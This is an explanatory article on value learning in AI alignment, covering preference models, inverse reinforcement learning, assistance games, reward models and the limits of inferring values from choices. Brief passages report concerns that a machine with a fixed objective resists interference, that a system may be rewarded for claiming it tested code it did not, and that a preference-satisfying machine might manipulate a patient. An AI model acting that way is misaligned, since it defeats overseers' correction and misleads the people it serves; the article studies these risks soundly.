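# Learning what people value, and whose experience an aligned AI system should track

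## Preference, value, welfare and experience

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system learn what people want or care about from evidence such as their choices, their answers to questions, or their ratings of what the system produces. It is one approach to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human aims and values, and it starts from the observation that programmers cannot simply write those aims down. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that outside the laboratory there is very little chance of specifying an objective completely and correctly, and that a capable machine with a fixed objective will resist attempts to interfere as it pursues that objective.

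Anyone who wants to learn people's values has to decide what would count as having learned them. The alignment target, meaning what the system should act in accordance with, might be a person's choices, her stated wishes, her feelings, what is good for her, or a standard she did not set. These can differ, though people often talk as if they were the same.

### Five words that come apart

A preference is a comparative attitude in which a person wants one option more than another or judges it better. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that the term can mean a disposition to choose an option, a liking for it, or a judgement that it is better all things considered. A smoker may choose a cigarette and enjoy it while judging that she would do better without it. Economists call a preference "revealed" if they infer it from choices and "stated"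 if the person reports it when asked.

Researchers represent preferences as numbers so that they can calculate with them. A utility function *U* gives each outcome a number so that *U(x)* > *U(y)* exactly when the person prefers *x* to *y*. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that such a function exists for anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms of rationality. Machine learning mostly uses a reward function, which gives a number to each state and action, and adds up these numbers over time. This sum has trouble representing the wish to keep a promise, because whether today's act keeps it depends on what the person said last month, which the designers may not have included in the description of today's state. Giving each option a single number also implies that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone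 who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better, without finding them equally good.

Values are what people appeal to when they explain their preferences: honesty, health, beauty, loyalty. Philosophers call such concepts thick, because they describe a thing and evaluate it at once. Suppose two diners both choose lentils over steak, one for the sake of animals and the other for the sake of her heart. Their preference is the same. Offer them a steak grown from cells, for which no animal died, and they part ways. This is why Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that a system which knows only what people prefer, and not why, will extend their preferences badly to options they have never met. (Economists and AI researchers also use "value" as a synonym for utility, which causes a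 good deal of confusion.)

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. *Humanity Compatible* (Wright, 2023) describes a patient who declines a treatment out of fear of the pain, although the treatment would serve the patient's overall good. This patient chooses against their own welfare out of weakness, but people may also do so out of generosity, as when someone gives up a career to nurse a brother and is worse off for it.

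Experience is how an episode feels while it lasts, which can differ from what a person prefers. A man who sits up all night with his dying father feels wretched but would not choose to be anywhere else. A woman who leaves money to an unborn grandchild has a preference whose fulfilment she will never experience.

A norm is a standard for what people may or ought to do, often attached to a role. A student might strongly prefer that her tutor write her essay for her, but the tutor ought to refuse and can know this without considering her preferences.

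### Ana's evenings

On 80 of 100 evenings, Ana keeps scrolling on her phone. She says she wants to be asleep by eleven. She feels mild pleasure while she scrolls. The next morning she remembers the evening as wasted, and a year later she no longer minds. Suppose her AI assistant can queue up the next video, dim the screen or lock the phone. Which of these five signals should it follow?

| Signal | When it arises | What an assistant that followed it would do |
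|---|---|---|
| She scrolls on 80 evenings of 100 | At the moment of choice | Keep the feed running |
| She wants to be asleep by eleven | When someone asks her | Lock the phone in time |
| She feels mild pleasure | While she scrolls | Leave her to it, or find videos that she enjoys more |
| She remembers a wasted evening | The next morning | Steer her towards evenings that she will be glad to look back on |
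| She no longer minds | A year later | Let the matter rest |

Ana's later indifference means we can't simply sort these signals into a real Ana, who wants to sleep, and a weak-willed one, who scrolls. It could mean that the evenings did her no harm, that she has forgotten them, or that she has got used to being tired. Her welfare is also distinct from all five signals, because lost sleep may be damaging her health whatever she says or feels about it. The signals leave out her values too. Asked why eleven, she might answer that she wants to be patient with her children at breakfast, a reason that appears nowhere in the table. Norms also apply to how a system helps her. A reminder and a locked phone both serve her stated wish, but plenty of people would accept a reminder from a machine and resent a locked phone.

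### Narrow and ambitious value learning

The answer matters more for some jobs than for others. A system that only has to learn which recipes Ana likes can go by what she cooks. This is narrow value learning, which Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, describes in *What is narrow value learning?* (2019) as producing the behaviour that people want in some limited domain, without expecting it to carry over to novel circumstances. In the simplest version, the system imitates a supervisor and so does no better than she does. If the supervisor instead compares attempts and picks the one she prefers, the system can surpass her, because people can often judge a performance that they could not give. The domain can be narrow or broad, and Shah's examples range from an algorithm that works out what food he likes to one that works out his life goals and helps him reach them. Nearly all the preference-learning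 research that he surveyed was narrow.

Ambitious value learning aims to capture everything a person cares about. In *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), Shah describes it as learning from human behaviour an explicit utility function, one good enough that a system maximising it could make the world better for humans than they could make it themselves. He treats this as a problem of definition, asking what behaviour we would want from the system and leaving aside how to compute it. He therefore grants the learner unrealistic resources, including unlimited computing power and the ability to place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of how she got there, and watch what she does. Better engineering will not help if nobody can define the utility function even with these resources. A successful definition would still leave practical dangers, such as the system acting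 on its utility function before it has finished learning it. Shah doubted that researchers should aim for ambitious value learning. One difficulty, he notes, is that people have not developed criteria for judging situations no human has yet faced.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw a similar line. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they usually know how to trade quality against cost, or time against comfort, and a single reward function can summarise what they want with little harm. The ratings that companies use to train language models are judgements of this limited type, such as how well a response follows instructions. They don't measure what is good for the user as a whole, let alone over several years. An assistant with power over Ana's evenings is acting outside this narrow domain, even if it controls only a phone.

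### Preferentism

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton give the name "preferentist" to the dominant approach in alignment, and break it down into four theses:

1. People's behaviour is well modelled as approximately maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. Rational agency consists in maximising expected utility, that is, the utility of each possible outcome weighted by its probability, and people should design and analyse AI systems by this standard.
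3. An AI system aligned with a single principal, the person on whose behalf it acts, does whatever best satisfies that person's preferences.
4. An AI system aligned with several principals does whatever best satisfies their preferences in aggregate.

The four authors challenge all of these views and think an assistant should follow the norms of its role instead. But they describe a cluster of views, and although most approaches assume two or more of them, it is possible to hold some and reject others. One can think people are poor maximisers and still want Ana's assistant to serve her preferences. One can also think the economist's model predicts her scrolling well but deny that anybody should act on the prediction.

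In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review led from Google Research, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 alignment papers to see how common these assumptions are. They started from four highly cited papers on training AI systems with human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept those that treated value alignment as a central concern. Two annotators then answered 13 questions about each paper. Of the 94 papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 91% did not mention which group of humans the values belonged to. Most (82%) used preferences as a proxy for values, while 9% used principles, and 87% used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly.

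The sample favours this result because papers that cite the founding works on learning from human preferences will tend to use preferences. Smart and colleagues also acknowledge that utility maximisation is an inherent part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to score well on a learned predictor of human ratings. The 82% and 87% figures therefore describe one research tradition, the one behind most chatbots, better than they describe alignment research as a whole. Some of the annotation was also unreliable. Annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure that discounts agreement by luck, where 1 is perfect) of 0.22. They agreed 51% of the time on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing, with a kappa of 0.13, so the finding that 53% of papers treat values as static deserves little weight.

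A review that built its sample differently lends some support to the claim that definitions are scarce. For *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) searched a general database of publications up to November 2023 and analysed 172 papers. They criticise definitions of "value alignment" more than definitions of "values", but the problem is similar. The definitions were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing, even though the screening favoured papers that attempted one.

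In a typical study from the Google-led review, a rater sees two answers from a language model and marks the better one. If the researchers have not said what values are, a reader cannot tell whether the mark shows what the rater would choose, what she enjoys or what she judges best, and these would differ for Ana.

### Why take preferences as the target

Some researchers, most clearly Russell, deliberately avoid the word "values". In passages from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, reprinted in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell says that talk of values makes people think he wants to install a moral code of his own design in machines. He wants to avoid doing that because getting the values right is so difficult and getting them wrong could be catastrophic. He proposes that machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while treating the predictions as uncertain and incomplete.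 That could mean billions of separate models, one per person. The proposal is attractive because it respects people's own judgement, so nobody else has to decide what a good evening is for Ana.

Preferences also leave traces that a machine can observe. Russell's new model for AI has three principles: the machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences; it is initially uncertain what those preferences are; and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Rival targets are harder to get at. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher, considers aligning AI with people's interests or well-being in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), and grants that nobody can observe interests directly. Researchers would have to work from what people believe contributes to their well-being and from studies of what makes a life go well. (He adds that disagreement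 about well-being is narrower than one might expect, so this is a handicap more than a refutation.)

Preferences need not be selfish or short-sighted. In *Human Compatible*, Russell says that the preferences he means "cover everything you might care about, arbitrarily far into the future." They include a mother's wish that her children flourish after her death and someone else's wish that whales survive. If an AI system aimed for pleasant feelings instead, the mother's wish would matter only through what somebody feels, and the system could satisfy her just as well with a comforting lie.

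On Russell's view, people's preferences are about whole future lives. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a summary of the last third of his book, explains this as a choice between films of the lives you might lead, each shown from start to finish. Ana's 80 evenings are therefore evidence about her preference, to be weighed with what she says and with the 20 evenings when she put the phone down. She might well pick the film in which she sleeps, so the fact that people choose badly is not an objection to Russell's view.

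Two other objections are stronger. The summary's author notes that there are far too many possible lives for a person to picture or a computer to compare, so somebody has to decide which details to leave out. Wright's objection is moral, and she illustrates it with the frightened patient. A machine built to satisfy preferences may conclude that the patient "really" wants the treatment, and then force or manipulate the patient into it. Russell could answer that people also prefer not to be manipulated, and that a machine that knew this would hold back. Wright anticipates this answer, but thinks the machine would still, at best, treat the patient like a child who refuses her medicine, whereas a machine built on Kant's ethics would first respect the refusal and then help with the fear. Russell's machine would weigh the refusal as one preference among others, while Wright thinks it counts because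 the decision belongs to the patient.

A further difficulty is that the preferences a system can observe are narrower than those that cover a person's whole life. An assistant can watch Ana scroll on a hundred evenings, but it only sees her choose between ten more minutes and lights out. Her preference between whole lives takes into account her children and her long-range plans, but nobody has ever observed her make that choice. To infer this broader preference from her evening choices, a system needs an account of how preferences lead to choices, including how often and in which direction those choices go wrong.

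## Inferring values from choices

The simplest account of how choices relate to values is that people choose what they prefer, which is the assumption behind revealed preference in economics. An assistant can use this rule to infer what Ana wants from what she did. If she could have had coffee but took tea, the assistant infers that she prefers tea.

### From a ranking to numbers

Choices between plain options give only a ranking. Von Neumann and Morgenstern got quantities by considering gambles as well. Their theorem covers anyone whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions:

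- **Completeness:** of any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if she ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- **Independence:** if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is.

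Someone who meets all four conditions ranks gambles by their expected utility. Her preferences determine the utilities except for the scale's zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Suppose Ana likes falling asleep at eleven best, scrolling second, and lying awake in the dark least. We can give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0. If she is indifferent between scrolling for certain and putting the phone away with a 70% chance of falling asleep and a 30% chance of lying awake, then scrolling has a utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

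The theorem is about what Ana prefers. Applying it to what she does requires the further assumption that she never chooses the option she likes less. Her record casts doubt on this assumption, because she scrolled on 80 of the 100 evenings. If nothing relevant changed between evenings, a person who always picked her preferred option would have scrolled on all of them or none, unless she were exactly indifferent.

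### Allowing for mistakes

Machine learning researchers usually handle this with the Boltzmann choice model, in which people sometimes choose the worse option, but less often the worse it is. The probability of a choice *c* is proportional to the exponential of its utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

The number β stands for how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0 she picks at random, and in the limit as β goes to infinity she always picks the best option.

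With two options, the odds of scrolling over going to bed are exp(β × gap), where the gap is the utility of scrolling minus the utility of bed. Ana's odds are 80 to 20, or 4, so β × gap must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. The gap is therefore 1.39 if β is 1, but 0.69 if β is 2. We can't tell from these hundred evenings whether Ana has a strong preference that she acts on unreliably or a weak one that she acts on reliably, and observing a thousand more evenings of the same sort would not help.

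More varied choices help a little. Suppose Ana also takes tea over coffee on 60 mornings of 100. The odds are 1.5, with a natural log of about 0.41. An assistant that assumes the same β at both times of day can conclude that the gap between scrolling and bed is about 3.4 times the gap between tea and coffee. But these choices are no evidence for that assumption, and many people choose more carelessly at midnight than at breakfast.

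The formula also makes some odd predictions. If Ana gets a second video app that she likes exactly as much as the first, her three options have weights of 4, 4 and 1. The model then predicts that she will go to bed on 11 evenings of 100 instead of 20, even though the second app gives her hardly any new reason to stay up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that other models of noisy choice exist. Marketing researchers often use random-utility models, which add random noise to each option's utility and assume that the person picks the highest total. Such a model can avoid the odd prediction by giving two near-identical apps the same noise.

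A more serious problem is that the Boltzmann model treats Ana's less frequent choice as the mistake. For any positive β, it assigns scrolling a higher utility than bed, so it counts her 20 early nights as lapses, while Ana would say the lapses were the other 80. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah argues that a system needs a good model of people's mistakes to do better for them than they would do themselves. Random noise is a poor model of someone who errs in the same direction four nights out of five, and a system cannot tell from choices alone which nights were the errors.

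### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ana's choice so far has been a single step. Most of what people do takes many steps, and the value of each depends on where it leads. Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy (a rule that picks an action in each state) that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal.

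In their simplest case, the inputs are the person's complete policy and the transition probabilities. An introduction from 2018, The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, explains the condition that a reward function has to meet. Label the action that the policy picks in each state a₁. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward in each state, P_a₁ and P_a are the matrices of transition probabilities for actions a₁ and a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The term (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state to someone who follows the policy. The factor in front of it compares where a₁ leads with where a leads. The condition holds when no departure from the policy leads anywhere better.

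Suppose that every ten minutes Ana can switch freely between scrolling and lying in bed, and that she always scrolls. The matrices then reduce to the requirement that the reward for scrolling be at least as large as the reward for bed. Rewards of 1 and 0 meet this requirement, and so do 5 and −3. Rewards of 0 and 0 also meet it, though they describe someone who cares about nothing. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy.

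They dealt with it by adding rules of thumb about what makes a good explanation. Among the rewards that pass, their program chooses one that makes the observed action beat the next-best action by as much as possible, within a bound on the size of the rewards. It also penalizes large rewards, which pushes the rewards for most states towards zero. A standard technique called linear programming finds the answer efficiently. For Ana, with a light penalty, the program would give scrolling the highest reward that the bound allows and bed the lowest. Because the programmer chose that bound, we can't learn anything about her from the size of the numbers.

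When people behave imperfectly, there may be no informative reward function that makes their behaviour optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore applied a Boltzmann model to whole sequences of actions. They wanted to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Their inputs were a map with over 300,000 road segments and satellite-positioning data from 25 drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as the number of miles on interstates and the number of hard left turns. The reward of a route is the sum of its features *f*, each multiplied by a weight θ, and its probability is

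P(route) = exp(θ · f) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. There is no separate β, because doubling β would have the same effect as doubling every weight.

The program starts with a guess at the weights and calculates how many miles the model predicts on each type of road and how many turns of each type. It compares these totals with what the drivers did. If the drivers made fewer left turns than the model predicted, the program lowers the weight on left turns, and it repeats this process until the totals match. Many distributions over routes would match the totals, but the model's distribution is the one with maximum entropy, which means it favours no route over another more than the totals require.

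The method produces a set of weights and a probability for each route. Ziebart and colleagues tested it on 7,403 trips kept out of the training data, giving it each trip's start and destination. On average, its most probable route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 72% for a rule that picks the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the driver's route on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest-route rule.

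A program can predict drivers' trips well without having found what the drivers wanted. Recovering their exact weights is an ill-posed problem, as Ziebart and colleagues acknowledge, because many sets of weights make the same trips optimal. When the feature totals match, a system that drives like the model will do as well as the drivers did, judged by the drivers' true weights on those features. That is good enough for recommending a route, but it gives much less assurance about a system that is meant to outdo the drivers or one that must choose between options quite unlike any they faced.

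The results also depend on where the noise enters. Suppose that three routes are equally good and two of them begin with the same turn. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. If the Boltzmann formula applies at each turn instead, the route that branches off alone gets one half and the others get one quarter each. A driver who takes all three equally often would then seem to dislike the route that branches off alone. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) uses the turn-by-turn version. Its method has the advantage of combining the evidence with prior knowledge to produce a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single answer.

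### Assistance games

A machine with such a distribution can measure its own uncertainty, and can ask or experiment before it does anything drastic. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) included this uncertainty in the definition of the problem. Its model gives a mathematical form to the three principles that Russell, a co-author, later set out in *Human Compatible*.

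"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" addresses two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that watches someone make her morning coffee and adopts her reward function will want coffee for itself. The paper instead gives the robot the fixed objective of maximising the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Second, the ordinary method assumes that people act as if no robot were there. Someone who wanted a robot to make her coffee would explain the steps and show it where she keeps the spare packets, though neither is an efficient way to make coffee.

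Their model, also called an assistance game, has two players, a human and a robot, who act in the same world and receive the same reward, which is the human's. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. At each step, both players act and see what the other did. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together earn the most reward on average. The robot learns and the human teaches because doing so earns them more reward, not because they have separate instructions to do so.

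Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one type or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she likes staples very slightly more. If she makes what she likes best, she makes two staples. A robot that expects this of her infers that θ is somewhere below 0.5, acts on the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. She does better by making one of each:

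| What the human makes | Worth to her | What the robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 paperclip and 1 staple | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 immediately and gains more than 4 later. Making staples yields 92(1 − θ) in total and making one of each yields 51, so the two are equal when θ is 41/92, or about 0.45. In the optimal equilibrium, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

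If Ana knew that her assistant was learning from her, she might shut her phone in a drawer for a week to show that she dislikes using it, even on evenings when a few videos would have done no harm. An assistant that mistook this for her ordinary behaviour would overestimate how much she dislikes the phone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a robot has to learn which parts of a grid are rewarding. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot lost less reward from not knowing which one applied after a demonstration designed to teach than after one that simply collected the most reward. Programs gave the demonstrations, so the experiment supports the claim that teaching helps but doesn't show how well people teach. The researchers also varied how rational the robot assumed its teacher to be, a setting that plays the same role as β. The robot did best with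 an intermediate value. It learns nothing from a demonstration it assumes is random, and if it assumes the teacher is perfectly rational, many reward functions predict the same path and it can't tell which is correct.

Exact solutions are hard to compute. When two players share a goal but each has private information, the computing time can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Because θ is the human's only private information in this game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reduce the game to a problem with a single decision-maker, which is much easier but can still be very demanding. Two years later, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) described the games as intractable until then. Its example is a human and a robot cooking a meal from a recipe that only the human knows. Assistance games always assume that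 the human knows θ, as this cook knows the recipe, and that is a lot to assume about Ana, who says one thing and does another.

### Comparing answers

Language models learn from a simpler type of choice. Hardly anyone could write down a reward function for a good summary, but most people can say which of two summaries is better. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, surveyed 95 papers, 50 of which used human feedback to steer large language models. The general recipe has four steps:

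1. Take a trained language model, often after further training on examples of good answers.
2. Have it write several answers to each prompt, and pay people to compare them.
3. Train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that people preferred.
4. Use reinforcement learning to adjust the first model so that its answers score highly.

The usual formula for step 3 is the Boltzmann model with β fixed at 1. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater picks A is

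P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

The loss for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gives to the answer the rater picked, and training minimizes the average loss. If answers A and B have equal scores, P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If A scores higher by 1.39, the model gives A a probability of 80%, so the loss is 0.22 when a rater picks A and 1.61 when a rater picks B. If 80 of 100 raters pick A, a gap of 1.39 gives the smallest average loss.

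The reward model therefore gives the same ln 4 as for Ana's evenings, and has the same weakness. Eighty raters might prefer A because it is far better, or because a small difference is easy to see. The single score also combines the preferences of people who may want different things.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so the scores have no natural zero. A reward model trained this way can rank one harmful answer above another without indicating that both are unacceptable. Kirk and colleagues found that raters mostly could not report when both answers were bad, because few researchers let them answer that neither option was good.

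Almost all the papers relied on crowdworkers, recruited through services such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. A crowdworker who compares two summaries applies a standard the researchers gave her, such as helpfulness or accuracy, rather than choosing one for her own use. Her judgment is evidence of how well the summaries meet that standard, as she understands it. The standards were often loose. According to Kirk and colleagues, many papers aimed at "high-quality" text with little discussion of why quality mattered or whether people agreed on what it was.

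A rater's feedback also depends on what she thinks the system did. If she cannot check whether an AI system tested its code, she may reward it for saying it did. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose modelling the evaluator's beliefs about the system's behaviour so that researchers can interpret her feedback better.

Written principles can do some of the raters' work. Kirk and colleagues describe a method from 2022 in which people write a "constitution", a list of principles, and an AI system applies it by giving the feedback during training. For that feedback, human judgement enters through the people who wrote the list. They were often the researchers themselves, who in at least 13 of the papers did some of the work, such as writing principles, prompts or test questions. (The search for papers ended in February 2023, so the survey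 describes the methods behind the first wave of chatbots.)

### What people never get to show

Inverse reinforcement learning, assistance games and methods based on comparisons all learn from what people do, but people care about much more than they have occasion to act on. Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalisation problem. For example, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had the chance to show it by running away from one. A system that had correctly learned every value he had expressed would still have to predict his other values.

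Statistics can predict whether someone will like unfamiliar music. Spotify, for example, recommends bands that a listener has never heard by comparing her with other listeners. De Font-Reaulx thinks this approach fails when an outcome matters to someone for reasons particular to her life, and when the outcome has no precedent, such as a new technology or a new type of catastrophe. The problem also grows with the system's power, because a system that could change almost anything would need to know what people think of almost anything, not just their taste in music.

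He is nevertheless fairly optimistic, because people solve the problem all the time. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin wants no scorpion in his bedroom tonight, because the cousin presumably values his health. People value many things as means to other things, so a system could infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome *o* as

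V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is the value of *o* for its own sake, and the impact is the difference that *o* makes, by the person's own beliefs, to the expected value of each other outcome *x*. In his example, Miriam gets vaccinated against flu. Suppose that having flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0, and that she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 10%. The impact of being vaccinated is then −10 − (−30) = 20. If she thought she was immune anyway, it would be 0.

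A program using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might observe Miriam getting a flu vaccine and infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It could not infer from this that she wants to avoid flu, so it would have no basis for predicting that she will keep away from a coughing colleague. De Font-Reaulx attributes this problem to representing values with a utility function, which can record that Miriam wants both the vaccine and her health, but not that she wants the vaccine for the sake of her health.

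His proposal handles scorpions well, because nearly everyone wants to stay healthy and believes that scorpions sting. It works less well for things that people value for their own sake, such as the preservation of the tiger and the proof of Fermat's last theorem, which are both on his own list of what people care about. If someone's other values give no hint that she cares about tigers, the formula cannot supply the missing r(o). The inference also depends on a person's beliefs and circumstances, which a system has to know or guess. For example, Miriam may have gone to the clinic because her employer insisted.

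*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on how language models extend people's preferences to new cases. In its example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant could conclude that she wants doctors who explain things, or that she wants family doctors.

Ashkinaze and colleagues showed nine widely used models 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user in which a moral value always went together with a superficial trait. For example, the user might always prefer an AI agent that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The models then had to predict whether the user would choose a harm-avoiding agent that writes informally or a fair one that writes formally. On average, they predicted the choice that matched the value only 30% of the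 time, compared with 50% by chance. All nine scored below chance, and the larger models did slightly worse than the smaller ones. Explicitly telling the models to go by the deeper value raised their scores somewhat, but not to chance.

This tested what models infer from examples in a prompt, so it does not show what they would learn if developers trained them on such choices. The examples also fitted both explanations equally well, so a model that predicted the formal agent made no logical error. Most people would probably assume that the user cares more about avoiding harm than about formal prose, but they would be relying on what they know about people in general. The forty choices contain no evidence for that assumption, because avoiding harm and formal prose always go together in them.

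## Why choices alone do not settle what a person values

More varied choices could have shown whether that imaginary user cared about avoiding harm or about formal prose. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that remains even if a system knows what a person would do in every situation she could face.

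### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as two parts. Her reward function R gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. Her planner p is the process, with all its biases, that turns a reward function into her policy π. A planner and a reward are compatible with her behaviour if

p(R) = π

They also suppose that the system already knows π perfectly, so it can predict everything Ana will do. Watching her for longer would teach it nothing, and its only remaining task is to split π into p and R.

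Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Ana might want sleep, or scrolling, or to ruin her eyesight, and each of these fits her behaviour perfectly if her planner would produce that behaviour whatever she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is without a further premise. They call the premises needed here normative assumptions, which concern which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, and no observation of behaviour can supply them.

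The ordinary ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning are milder than an error about the planner, which can reverse Ana's ranking of options. The zero point and unit of her rewards are arbitrary, but changing them doesn't change her ranking. Observing her in different surroundings can remove some other ambiguities if she acts optimally. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, in a standard model of noisy choice with fixed surroundings and a fixed discount rate, behaviour determines the reward up to a "potential". A potential adds a bonus when a person enters a state and subtracts it, with interest, when they leave. These bonuses cancel out, so they don't change which behaviour is best in those surroundings.

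### Three explanations that fit perfectly

The theorem covers policies that pick one definite action in each state. Suppose that the state includes everything that sways Ana, such as how tired she is and what is in her feed, so that π picks scrolling on 80 evenings and bed on 20. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that fit any such policy:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about Ana |
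|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π picks, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does, every evening |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π picks, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants |

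All three explanations correctly predict what she did on all hundred evenings. An assistant that believed the first would have no reason to do anything. If it believed the second, it would protect her 80 late nights and her 20 early ones alike. If it believed the third, it would try to reverse her choice on every evening.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure how bad a wrong guess could be using regret, the amount of reward a policy loses compared with the best policy available. They use a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the system does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function. Ana's behaviour cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with what she does.

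Suppose her assistant must either lock the phone or queue another video each evening, and the right choice is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1. If she wants to scroll, always locking the phone loses 2 an evening compared with the right choice, which is the worst possible result. Locking it every other evening loses 1 on average whichever she wants. No policy can guarantee a smaller loss, because for every reward function she might have, she might instead have its negative, and a policy that does better under one does worse under the other.

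*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a similar limit for systems that learn from a person's archive. Suppose two possible worlds produce exactly the same archive, but the person would want a different action in each. A program that picks the first action with probability q picks the second with probability at most 1 − q, so in at least one of the worlds it is right at most half the time. Adding another ten years of the same diaries does not raise this limit. The paper concludes that more data cannot make up for a missing kind of evidence, but it does not conclude that machines cannot learn preferences.

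### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A program that outputs a compatible pair needs only a few extra symbols to apply p to R and compute π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. A few extra symbols are also enough to turn π into any of the three pairs in the table, so these pairs are about as simple as an explanation of Ana's behaviour can be.

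The pair that most people would consider sensible is probably more complicated, though Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of those people would have to specify how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

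This argument has a gap, because showing that the sensible pair is complicated does not show that it is more complicated than Ana's behaviour, which is itself enormously complicated. If her behaviour comes from goals, habits and lapses, the shortest program that reproduces it might have to represent them. Armstrong and Mindermann's best answer is that the sensible pair contains more than her behaviour does, because it also determines how far each of her actions falls short of her goals. Nobody has found a short procedure for working that out from behaviour alone. NeurIPS's reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) were divided. One referee thought the submitted version had not justified its assumption about complexity, but found the explanation in the authors' reply convincing.

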